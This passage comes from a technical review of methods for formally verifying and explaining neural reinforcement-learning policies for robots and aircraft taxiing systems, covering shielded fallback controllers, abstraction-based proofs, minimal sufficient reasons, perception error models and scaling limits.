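The most direct way to make a proof apply to the robot is to let the verified model control it. Safety then no longer depends on the original network, but the robot performs only as well as the model, which for walking robots is much worse than the network. Delgrange and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training policies that take only the abstract state as input. The policy and model then always select the same action, though the model can still mispredict its effect.

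Another way is to leave the network in charge and use the simple controller only when needed. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, do this with a method called Revel. The combined policy h consists of a network f, a simple controller g and a set of states φ:

h(s) = f(s) if every state that could follow f(s) lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise

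The set φ is an inductive invariant, which means that it includes every start state and no unsafe state, and that g never moves the robot out of it. If the network's action would keep the robot in φ, the action is safe because g can take over at the next step. Otherwise, g acts immediately. Either way the robot stays in φ, so the proof covers the combined policy without requiring verification of the network.

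On the rail, φ is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. When the faulty network outputs a move to the right from 0.75, the check calculates that the robot would land at 1.05 and switches control to the tree, which moves the robot left to 0.45. The robot would be safe even if the network were completely different from the tree, so this argument does not depend on the 99 per cent fidelity.

But a small φ restricts the network, so Revel improves the simple controller during training. It starts with a controller that an engineer wrote and proved safe. It then repeatedly trains a network to copy the current controller, improves the network by reinforcement learning with the check in place, and fits a new simple controller to the result. The new controller has a linear formula in each region, and Revel accepts only formulas it can prove safe. In a simulation of one car following another, the car braked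 early when the fallback was a fixed simple controller, while Revel's improved fallback let it close the gap faster without crashing.

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated tasks. A standard learning algorithm and one that limits expected safety cost each violated the safety requirement during training in eight of the ten. Revel rules out such violations within its model, and it did about as well as the standard algorithm or better in seven tasks. In eight tasks, proving new controllers safe took an average of 87 per cent of the training time, and in one of those tasks it took about seven hours. At the time, Anderson and colleagues could not verify any of their networks directly within half an hour. Tools such as CORA now verify some small networks in seconds, so the fallback is no longer the only practical option for those.

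A predecessor, *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), finds the simple controller after training by filling in a program template until the program both resembles the network and meets the specification. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) also uses counterexamples to search for such programs, with the goal of making shields that interfere less.

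The proof depends on a worst-case model of the dynamics, which must include everything that could follow an action. Anderson and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for every task, replacing curves such as sines with straight lines above and below them. The proof covers only safety. If the network proposed only dangerous moves, the simple controller would always be in charge, and the robot might never reach its goal. Le and colleagues' shield has a similar structure but no such proof, because both the risk estimate that triggers it and the policy that takes over are learned.

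### Proving how far apart the two can be

When neither replacing nor overriding the network is acceptable, a proof about the surrogate can still hold for the network, provided the two never differ by more than a known amount. The verifier treats the difference as a disturbance, like wind pushing the robot a little at every step, and proves that the surrogate is safe despite it.

Suppose the network on the rail always moves in the same direction as the tree, but the lengths of their moves can differ by up to d. The robot then stays between 0.2 − d and 0.8 + d, because a move to the right starts at 0.5 or below and so ends at 0.8 + d at most. The same argument gives the lower limit for moves to the left. The network is therefore safe forever if d is at most 0.2, which is large compared with the tree's moves of 0.3.

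The proof requires a bound on the largest difference between the network and the surrogate, not the average difference. The faulty network differs from the surrogate by 0.6 between 0.750 and 0.756, so the proof correctly fails. Finding the largest difference involves only a single step, which avoids chaining many copies of the network together, and current verifiers can often do it for small networks. But the proof may also fail for a safe network if the surrogate is a poor copy somewhere, even if the difference there is harmless.

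When there are only a few discrete actions, two policies choose either the same action or different ones in a given state, so there is no small difference to bound. A verifier can instead bound the probability that the network chooses each action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for networks that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. For each group of states, it computes lower and upper bounds on each action's probability that hold for every state in the group. It combines these bounds with an abstraction of the environment to build a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are intervals. Solving this process gives an upper bound on the real probability of failure.

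For example, if the network brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97 everywhere in a group, and not braking leads to a collision half the time, the chance of a collision per visit is at most 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. CAPS would use the average over recorded visits, which can be lower than the true risk in some states. In the corridor, the interval for the chance of hitting the wall would run from 0 to 1, which is too wide to prove anything but correctly shows that the verifier has to separate slow robots from fast ones. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) earlier built a finite abstraction of a neural controller's execution to find start states from which the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps stays below a limit.

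### Abstractions that contain every real run

The last approach builds the abstraction from the network itself instead of from recordings. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) does this with the predicate abstraction described earlier. To decide whether to draw an arrow from one group of states to another, a solver checks whether the network's action leads from any state in the first group to the second. Each check needs only one copy of the network. No real transition can be missing, so if no path leads to an unsafe group, the original policy is safe.

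A path that does lead there may be spurious for two reasons. The robot may be unable to follow it under any policy, because each arrow exists for some state in a group but not for the one the robot arrives in. Or the robot could follow it, but the network would choose a different action along the way. The tool first looks for a real sequence of states along the path, ignoring the network, and then runs the network on each of those states. If the network chooses every action on the path, the violation is real. If it doesn't, the tool adds conditions that split the group and starts again.

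On the rail, the group "x > 0.5" has an arrow to the unsafe states because the faulty network moves right at 0.75. Suppose the tool first tries the path from 0.72. A move to the right would end at 1.02, outside the safe range, but the network moves left at 0.72. The tool can then add the condition "x < 0.75", which separates this harmless state from the one that caused the arrow. Further rounds narrow the groups until the tool finds a real crash.

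The experiments suggest that spurious counterexamples are common. The tool analysed 27 networks with two layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, trained on planning tasks such as stacking blocks and sliding tiles. It proved 14 of them safe, found real violations in six and reached no answer for the other seven within 12 hours. For each of the 14 safe networks, it found at least one spurious counterexample before completing the proof. The proof for one sliding-tile network took 72 rounds, and every counterexample before the last round was spurious. For another sliding-tile network, the tool needed 26 rounds to find a real violation only two steps long.

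Vinzent and colleagues compared their method with general-purpose ones, none of which proved any network safe, although some found violations faster. Their proofs took between 9 seconds and nearly 12 hours, and the tasks have whole-number variables with limited ranges, unlike a robot's continuous distances and angles. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the approach also requires access to the network's weights and a formal model of the task. Because CAPS needs neither, it works with any recorded policy, but its graphs can't provide the same guarantee.

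*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to tasks with chance events. The extended method can decide whether the probability of a violation stays below a given limit, and repeated runs produce upper and lower bounds on that probability. Le and colleagues used Storm for the same kind of question. Refinement is much more complex than in the original method, because a probabilistic counterexample is more intricate than a single path and can be spurious in more ways.

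## What do the simplified models explain, and to whom?

An explanation of a policy has to be true of the policy, a person has to be able to follow it, and it has to help that person do something, such as predict the robot's next action, find a fault or decide when to take over. An explanation can meet one of these requirements and fail another. An abstraction that provably contains every real run is true of the policy but may have far too many states to read. A five-node decision tree is easy to read, but if it often disagrees with the policy, it gives the wrong reasons for the robot's actions.

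A surrogate's return is a poor guide to how well it describes the original network. Qian, Guo and Zhao (*ReShap*, 2026) distilled a lunar-landing network into a decision tree and into logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted sums of the inputs into action probabilities. The tree chose the network's action in 78 per cent of states and the formula in 73 per cent, yet the tree earned only 46 per cent of the network's return, while the formula earned 198 per cent. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure, which makes sense if the surrogate will control the lander. But the formula describes the network less accurately than the tree does, and its high return is itself a sign that it behaves differently from the network.

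Even if a program matches a policy's every action, it doesn't necessarily show how the policy chooses them. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator into a program. The expert applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. The program always chose the same amounts, but it tests differences such as nitrogen minus days since planting, which has no physical meaning. An agronomist confirmed that the program relies on sensible variables, but someone reading it would not discover that the expert follows a fixed schedule of three dates.

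### Which inputs are enough to fix the action?

A minimal sufficient reason is one precise answer to "why did the robot do that?" It is a set of inputs that determines the action whatever values the other inputs take, and that no longer does so if any input is removed from the set.

Suppose a decision tree makes a car brake if the car in front is less than 5 metres away, and otherwise if its own speed exceeds 29 metres per second. At 7 metres and 30 m/s the car brakes, and the path through the tree contains the conditions that the distance is at least 5 metres and the speed is above 29 m/s. But the speed alone is sufficient, because at 30 m/s the car brakes at any distance. The path is correct but misleading, since it lists a distance of at least 5 metres among the reasons for braking.

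At 4 metres and 30 m/s, the tree's path includes only the distance. The distance and the speed are each sufficient on their own, so the path shows only one of the action's two minimal reasons.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the reason it contains, even in the smallest possible tree for a task. It also reports many paths with unnecessary variables in practice. In a tree of depth six trained on the "car" data set, 86 per cent of the paths contained at least one, and in the worst path four out of five variables were unnecessary. On the "bank" data set, the share was only 5 per cent. These trees are classifiers rather than robot policies, but a decision tree policy with single-variable tests has the same structure.

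An algorithm can quickly remove the unnecessary variables. For each leaf whose action differs from the chosen one, it lists the variables whose conditions the current state violates. A sufficient reason must include at least one variable from each list. The braking tree has a single leaf without braking, which requires a distance of at least 5 metres and a speed of at most 29 m/s. At 7 metres and 30 m/s, the state violates only the speed condition, so the speed is the reason. At 4 metres and 30 m/s, it violates both conditions, so either variable alone is a sufficient reason.

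### Proving a reason for a network

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves to go through, so *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses a verifier. The method starts with every input fixed at its current value and tries to free the inputs one at a time. Each time, the verifier searches for values of the free inputs that would change the action. If it finds none, the input stays free. Otherwise, the input is fixed again as part of the reason for the action. Explaining one decision by the Turtlebot, which has nine inputs, takes nine checks.

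The result can depend on the order. In a toy network with three inputs, this procedure can return the first two, even though the third alone is enough. Finding the smallest reason takes more work.

A reason of this kind can reveal a fault. If the robot drives forward and the front reading isn't part of the reason, the robot would have driven forward with any front reading in the permitted range, including one from an obstacle directly ahead.

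But the guarantee holds only for the exact input values in the reason, so a reason containing a front reading of 0.42 metres guarantees nothing at 0.43. A tree's condition, such as "speed above 29 m/s", covers a range. The verifier also lets the free inputs take combinations that no real room would produce, so a reason may include inputs that never matter in practice.

The reason for a run of several steps lists inputs at each step that together determine the whole sequence of actions. When the Turtlebot turns, most of its readings move to the neighbouring sensor, so fixing one sensor's reading at one step also fixes its neighbour's at the next. Explaining each step separately ignores this link and so lists the same reading repeatedly. The table gives averages for 647 Turtlebot runs of one to eight steps, counting only those that finished within the time limit.

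| Method | Time | Inputs in the reason | Runs finished | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all steps in one query | 1,084 s | 6 | 91% | Minimal |
| Explain each step separately | 1 s | 24 | 100% | Sufficient only |
| Go through the steps in order, keeping earlier reasons fixed | 764 s | 6 | 97% | Minimal |
| Collect the changes that could alter an action, then combine them | 267 s | 5 | 97% | Smallest possible |

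In a simulated grid world, five of 64 inputs were enough to determine a run of eight moves. The five inputs described part of the agent's starting position and one sensor reading at the sixth step. A person can easily follow such a short explanation, but it takes some thought to see that the agent would have made the same moves whatever the other sensors had detected.

Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate, without proof, how much each input matters. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one input, and SHAP averages how much the output changes when an input's value becomes known. Each method could choose as many inputs as the smallest proven reason contained. On the Turtlebot, LIME's choice was a sufficient reason in 20 per cent of single decisions and SHAP's in 23 per cent. For runs of two or more steps, neither figure exceeded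 2.1 per cent.

This test is strict because one wrong input makes a set of the smallest possible size fail, and neither method is designed to find sufficient reasons. The result therefore doesn't make their rankings worthless, but an engineer can't conclude from a high ranking that the highlighted inputs determined the action.

Bassan and colleagues' networks are small, with two layers of 32 units for the Turtlebot. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) cut the time needed to compute explanations for image classifiers by 36 to 56 per cent on three standard image collections, by working with a simplified network and refining it where necessary. The same gain has not yet been shown for a robot controller over many steps.

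### Why this action and not another?

A contrastive explanation, also called a counterfactual, gives a change that would have led to a different action. At 7 metres and 30 m/s, the car would not have braked if its speed had been 28 m/s. At 4 metres and 30 m/s, both the distance and the speed would have had to change.

Every sufficient reason contains at least one input from every such set of changes, since otherwise the change could be made without altering any input in the reason. The fastest method for finding the smallest reason in the table uses this fact. Izza and colleagues show that a tree has at most one minimal contrastive explanation for each leaf with a different action, so a program can list them all quickly even when there are very many sufficient reasons.

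Describing a change in the inputs may still not answer the user's question. If a warehouse worker asks why the robot didn't turn right, the useful answer is what would have gone wrong if it had. Rieder and colleagues' execution trees show this for actions that a shield has blocked.

Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *EAGER*, start from the alternative that the user expected, which they call a foil. Because the user's understanding of the task is unknown, the system arranges simplified models of the task from least to most detailed and searches for the simplest one that still shows why the foil fails. For example, one model might record only which quarter of the floor the robot is in, and a more detailed one its exact grid cell. The first is enough to answer the user if the whole right-hand side is closed, but the second is needed if only a single cell is blocked.

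The project described in the *EAGER* poster is aimed at people who are not robotics experts. Srivastava and Kambhampati point out that only about 2 per cent of the US workforce has a bachelor's degree in computer science or mathematics. The poster outlines the approach but reports no results.

### Explaining a whole run

An operator watching the Turtlebot in its left-right loop would ask why it never arrives. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) define sufficient reasons that explain temporal-logic properties of an entire run, such as never arriving.

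The main example is a scheduler that shares a resource between two users, who could be two robots with one charger. Once robot 1 has asked for the charger, robot 2 can never have it. If both ask at every step, robot 2 waits forever, and robot 1's request at the first step is a minimal sufficient reason for that wait. A later request alone would not be enough, because robot 2 could have been charging before then.

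Some properties have no minimal set of events that explains them. If robot 1 gets the charger infinitely often, any infinite set of its requests is a sufficient reason, and removing one request always leaves another infinite set. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow the reason to be a temporal property. In this example, the reason is □◇request₁, which means that robot 1 requests the charger infinitely often.

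Each behaviour provably has exactly one weakest reason of this temporal kind, which is the set of all input sequences that lead to that behaviour. The reason is therefore the same for every run that shows the behaviour. This makes it exact, but for a complicated system it can be nearly as complicated as the system itself. The method also needs a finite model, so for a robot the reason would only be as reliable as the abstraction it came from.

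A temporal-logic formula can also summarise a policy's objectives. The University of Illinois laboratory page *Explainable and Verifiable Learning*, updated in February 2026, describes inferring such formulas with neurosymbolic or heuristic search but gives no results. For the looping Turtlebot, the formula could include □ ¬collision (never collide) but not ◇ target (eventually reach the target), which would show the operator which objective is missing.

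Many formulas fit the same recordings. If the target was always at the east end of the corridor, "eventually reach the target" and "eventually reach the east end" fit equally well, and they differ only when someone moves the target. An inferred formula is therefore a hypothesis about the policy until a verifier proves it or new runs contradict it. Its advantage is that a verifier can work with it directly.

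### Trees that people can trace but not hold in their heads

Kohler and colleagues (2024) object that VIPER's trees are explainable only in a limited sense. One can always list the tests that led to an action, but people can't carry out a deep tree's computations themselves. Such trees lack what is usually called simulatability.

The objection covers both working out a single action and reading the whole policy, two tasks that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) separate in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. The drone trees described earlier, for example, suit the first task far better than the second. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree for someone who wants to understand the whole policy.

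The 2025 work measures the first task by how long a computer needs to choose an action, and the second by the policy's size in bytes. Decision time also depends on the software that runs the policy. In the 2024 work, a tree with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per decision in a standard software library and 79 microseconds as a plain Python program, although a reader would face essentially the same tests. In 2025 the team therefore rewrote every policy as a plain sequence of operations before measuring it. Across roughly 40,000 distilled policies, no single type offered the best balance of simplicity and return on every task.

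These measures are still imperfect substitutes for people. One rewritten policy for the mountain-car task compares three formulas, the first of which is 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575. Most people take longer to multiply a velocity by 30.830 than to compare two numbers, while a computer does both almost equally quickly.

One reply to the objection is to shorten the policy. INTERPRETER, a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues, limits the number of leaves in a decision tree, removes variables that never change and allows tests on the difference between two variables. It then writes the tree as a Python program. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the network in six of eight Atari games, but the method failed to control a simulated two-legged walker.

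Another reply is that people can edit a tree even if they can't simulate all of it. In the game Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the reward doesn't encourage it to bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the extracted program that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver on board. The share of runs in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

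In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9 per cent correlated during training, so the mistake doesn't affect the score there. It does reduce performance in a modified game where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Correcting that variable prevented the loss without retraining.

These edits show that a readable policy is easy to repair once someone knows what is wrong. They are weaker evidence that reading the policy helps people find faults, because earlier research had already described both of these. The edits also change the program but leave the original network as it was.

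A third way to meet the objection is to explain only the current case, as minimal sufficient reasons and Rieder and colleagues' local trees do. The size of the whole policy then matters much less, but the operator loses the overview, as with any local explanation.

### Tests with people

In a small user study by Kohler and colleagues (2024), nineteen machine-learning practitioners looked at Pong policies from four methods, including INTERPRETER. They rated how well they could see which inputs matter, how the policy uses them, and whether it chooses the right action for the right reason. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings on all three questions. But the study recorded opinions and did not test whether participants could predict an action or find the misplaced variable. Machine-learning practitioners are also unusually comfortable with Python, and Kohler and colleagues call for a more diverse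 group.

Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants four situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded accuracy and response time, as well as trust, which participants rated on a five-point scale at the end.

The study tests whether people can trace a tree, but it barely tests whether they understand the policy. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one example, the reader goes right because feature 13 (6.81) is more than 0.81, then left because feature 7 (0.00) is less than 1.97, and reaches action 7 because feature 11 (11.71) is less than 20.08. Someone could get every step right without learning whether the player is fleeing from a ghost or heading for food. The study also used only one kind of model, so it can't show that a tree helps more than a formula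 or no explanation.

Qian and colleagues used a language model to put their trees into everyday language, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Kohler and colleagues warn that a language model may describe such a policy based on what its training data contained about the game, so the explanation could sound sensible even if the policy is not.

Robotics researchers sometimes borrow measures from human studies instead of running new studies. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) fit a small tree to each of several neurons in a robot's network to describe when that neuron responds. They count the paths in each tree, the conditions on each path and the new concepts a reader has to learn. An earlier study of rule-based explanations found that such counts are closely related to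 people's response times and satisfaction.

For simulated running robots, the simplest type of network needed 3.9 paths per neuron, compared with 5.6 to 6.0 for the others. In one half-cheetah policy, a neuron responded most strongly when a foot touched down too early or the robot was about to flip forward. An operator could use that neuron as a warning signal. But the trees explain only when a neuron responds, which is just part of why the robot acts as it does. The borrowed measures also can't show whether an operator would react in time.

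Rieder and colleagues likewise justify their risk-sorted trees by size and accuracy, not by tests with operators. Bassan and colleagues compare their reasons by size and computing time, assuming that shorter reasons are more meaningful.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study that directly tests whether people can predict what a robot will do. Participants watch demonstrations of a robot's policy in sample environments, then take tests in environments they haven't seen. One group takes ordinary tests, another also gives explanations, and a third works with examples that contain errors. Everyone sees the same demonstrations and learns one policy for a taxi task and one for a skateboard task, in random order, so any difference between the groups should come from the test format. The same design could compare a group that studies a decision tree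 with one that only watches the robot.

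## What do verification and explanation require in practice?

Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator and a reward. To prove a property of the finished policy, an engineer also needs a model of the dynamics, a few meaningful state variables, a written specification, a set of start states, a horizon, and enough memory and time. For a robot that steers by camera, the engineer also needs a model of its perception errors.

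### What the engineer has to supply

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a simulated car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1, 20 times a second. The dynamics are

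new distance = distance − 0.05 × speed

new speed = speed − 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40u)

This model has no margin for error. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. If a wet road makes the brakes a tenth weaker, it needs about 61 metres and hits an obstacle 60 metres away that it would have avoided in the model. An engineer can add a disturbance with a stated bound, and the proof then covers every value within that bound. The proof doesn't apply to the real car if the bound is too small, and it may fail for a safe car if the bound is too large. Without any model of the dynamics, only single-step checks are possible. Marzari and colleagues count this limitation as an open problem, because most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics.

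Distance and speed are enough to describe the braking task. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives the verifier 10,000 cells to check. Four variables divided the same way would give 100 million cells. The camera image has 32 × 32 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 2 × 10³⁰⁸ possible images.

The choice of start states determines whether a proof can succeed and how much it covers. The verifier found crashes from 3,464 of the 10,000 cells, mostly because of the start states chosen. The braking constants imply that no controller could stop in time from about 32 per cent of the start states, such as 20 metres away at top speed. If an engineer makes the set too small, the proof succeeds but covers few of the situations the car will meet.

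The horizon is 11.9 seconds. This is enough here because even a car that never brakes rolls to a stop from top speed in that time (30 / 2.53 = 11.9). A warehouse robot that works all day has no such natural end, so it needs either one of the earlier proofs that have no time limit or a new proof for each stretch of work.

Computing time was the largest requirement. Verifying the whole start set with grayscale images took 1,043 hours, or 43 days, on a high-end graphics processor. With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues settled just over 80 per cent of the cells in 550 hours and expect the complete job to take about 3,600 hours. When time or memory runs out, as it did for most of VESPA's cart-pole trees, the safety of the remaining cases is undecided.

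The specification can be the hardest part to agree on. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft near the centreline while it taxis. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Two later studies of camera-based taxiing set the limit at 8 metres (the edge of the taxiway) and 10 metres (the edge of the runway). An aircraft 5 metres off the line would count as safe in both studies but violate Boeing's requirement. Manganaris and colleagues note that specifications become harder to write as the system becomes harder to model.

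Explaining a controller takes less mathematics than verifying it but more knowledge of the user. The method of Rieder and colleagues requires only the model and specification that their shield already uses. Named predicates such as "distance to the nearest hole" are optional, but trees can become too large to read without them. Someone also has to decide what the explanation is for. A pilot who may have to take over needs to know within seconds whether the aircraft is drifting toward the edge, while an engineer looking for a fault needs to know which images the network misreads.

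### From images to states

The perception gap arises because most of the proofs described so far start from positions, angles and speeds, while a camera supplies only pixels. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway from four metres left of its centreline.

The taxiing system shows where the difficulty lies. A network estimates the aircraft's offset from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula turns them into a steering angle:

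steering angle = −0.74 × estimated offset − 0.44 × estimated heading error

The formula is easy to verify, but the estimates are not. In one version of TaxiNet, the average error was 1.185 metres for the offset and 7.86 degrees for the angle. The offset error alone is nearly as large as the 1.5 metres that Boeing allowed.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first analyses the controller and the aircraft together without assuming anything about the network, so the network's estimates of the aircraft's position can take any value, whatever the true position. No controller is safe in this case, since a network that always reports "too far left" would make the controller steer the aircraft off the right-hand side. The analysis is useful because it produces a list of assumptions about the estimates that would make the system safe. Someone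 must then show that the network satisfies them.

### Bounding the error

Lin and colleagues assume that the estimate equals the true state plus an error of limited size, and that the error always takes its most harmful value. For the taxiing formula, they can calculate this worst case exactly, and if the aircraft is unsafe, the calculation also gives the errors that would drive it off the runway. For a neural controller, a verifier first has to bound the outputs that the errors could cause, which makes the result more conservative.

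Even a modest error can use up most of the safety margin. If the network always places the aircraft one metre too far right, the formula stops correcting when the aircraft is one metre left of the line. With a limit of 1.5 metres, that leaves half a metre for everything else. An engineer can always choose an error bound large enough to cover every image, but then a single image spoiled by glare may determine the bound for all the others.

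*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore uses bounds that hold with high probability. Conformal prediction derives such a bound from measured errors. If an engineer sorts the errors on 1,000 test images from smallest to largest, the error on a new image has at least a 99 per cent chance of being no larger than the 991st, provided the new image comes from the same source. This guarantee applies to a single image, so if the errors are independent, a robot that processes 300 images has only about a 5 per cent chance of staying within the bound on all of them. The 2025 method is meant to give a stronger guarantee, with reachable sets that contain the robot's state with high confidence over the whole horizon.

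A related method in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the safe range into 15 states, combining five offsets with three headings. It applies conformal prediction to the network that recognises these states, so that the network returns a set of possible states instead of a single one. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that the guarantee for such sets assumes that the images in use resemble those in the test set, but a new controller may take the aircraft to different places and so change the mix of images.

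### Counting the errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, then compared TaxiNet's answers with the truth on 11,108 images from an industrial partner. These are the results for position:

| True position | Images | Network's answer is correct | Network's answer is "centre" |
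|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

The network is least accurate near the edges, where mistakes matter most and the fewest images are available to measure them. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found the same pattern in another taxiing study, where the vision network caused additional failures mainly near the sides of the runway.

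These errors also affect explanations. If the network estimates that an aircraft far to the left is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the controller in this study keeps it going straight. A decision tree that copies the controller perfectly would give "on the centreline and pointing straight" as the reason, which correctly describes the controller's input but not the aircraft's actual state.

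Because the table is small, a model checker can compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, however large the network is. But the calculation assumes that the network's errors are independent from one step to the next. Under this assumption, the probability that the network places a far-left aircraft in the centre five times in a row is only 0.8 per cent. If the cause is a shadow that lasts for all five images, the probability could be close to 38 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images.

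Scarbro and Mangal add a margin of error to account for having few images. At 95 per cent confidence, the 25 per cent figure for far-left aircraft becomes a range of about 21 to 30 per cent, and the figure for the centre becomes a range of 83 to 85 per cent. Their shield uses such intervals to keep a range of probabilities for where the robot is.

One of their examples has two states. Before the next observation, the probability of being in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The observation that arrives has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of being in state 1 is

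(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires a probability of 0.6 blocks it.

The guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is (βγ)ᴴ, where β is the required probability that an action is acceptable and γ is the probability that an acceptable action keeps the robot safe for one step. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability falls to 36 per cent after 20 steps and below 1 per cent after 100. Scarbro and Mangal warn that this bound can become useless even when the measured safety is high. The method with the guarantee was practical for tasks with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344. A less computationally demanding version, which samples possible probabilities, worked on all four tasks but lacks the guarantee.

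### Generating the images

A third approach keeps the perception network and replaces only the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained an image generator on 10,000 runway pictures from a flight simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, and produces an 8 × 16 pixel image. Feeding this image directly into the perception network joins the two into a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which ordinary verification tools can handle.

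Katz and colleagues divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts at any offset within the limits and with a reasonably small heading error. Within 16 seconds, the set of possible states shrinks to a region near the centreline and stays there.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator's training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. To check how well the generator covers its training pictures, they calculated how far each one is from the nearest image it can make. This can reveal a bad generator, such as an early version that could hardly produce the painted dashes of the centreline. Conditions that are also missing from the training pictures would go undetected.

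The state variables can also leave out information that affects safety. In the 2022 study, the set of start states from which the aircraft failed changed with its position along the runway, so offset and heading alone don't determine whether the aircraft is safe. Katz and colleagues intended their two extra numbers to capture such differences, but neither number has a fixed physical meaning.

Akinwande and colleagues' generator uses physical quantities such as lighting for these extra inputs, so an engineer can state which range of conditions a proof covers. On colour images of the braking task, it has 29,000 parameters, while an earlier generator has 3.86 million and made the verification problem too large for the graphics processor's memory. The new generator is also more accurate, with an image similarity score of 0.823 compared with 0.489 for the earlier one, where 1 is a perfect match.

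For taxiing, they tested only image quality, where the gain was much smaller (0.904 compared with 0.855). All their images come from simulators, and they state that no formal guarantee links the generator to a real camera.

### Transformers, diffusion and vision-language-action policies

Many recent robot policies are far larger than any network in these proofs, and they use components that verifiers handle poorly. Transformers, for example, rely on attention, which computes weights from the input and uses them to average other values from the same input. If attention averages two values that are both 5, with weights w and 1 − w, the result is always 5. But a verifier that treats the two weights as independent, each between 0.2 and 0.8, can only bound the result between 2 and 8. This imprecision accumulates over many layers.

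Akinwande and colleagues measured the cost on their braking task. They gave the verifier about ten hours for each of three perception networks.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Large, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The most accurate network, which uses attention, is the hardest to verify. Verifying 10,000 cells for it would take more than a year on one processor. The complete colour results therefore use the network without attention, although its distance errors are more than twice as large.

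A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such policies often have billions of parameters, and one with three billion is about 1,700 times as large as the largest network in the table. Their specifications are also harder to write, because an instruction like "put the cup on the shelf" doesn't define a set of safe states, and people can phrase it in countless ways.

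Diffusion policies are harder to verify because they run the network several times to refine random numbers into each action. With ten runs per action, a proof over 20 actions has to cover 200 runs of the network.

Two surveys from 2026 leave these policies to future research. Manganaris and colleagues find that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks without such parts, though there is early work on transformers and diffusion models. Marzari and colleagues' comparison includes one method for transformers, but that method checks single decisions and does not apply directly to trained reinforcement-learning policies.

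Verifying a policy with memory also requires knowing which memory contents can actually occur. Standard tools include many that no real history would produce, which leads to false alarms. Marzari and colleagues know of no practical way to distinguish these from the contents that can occur.

### Monitoring instead of proof

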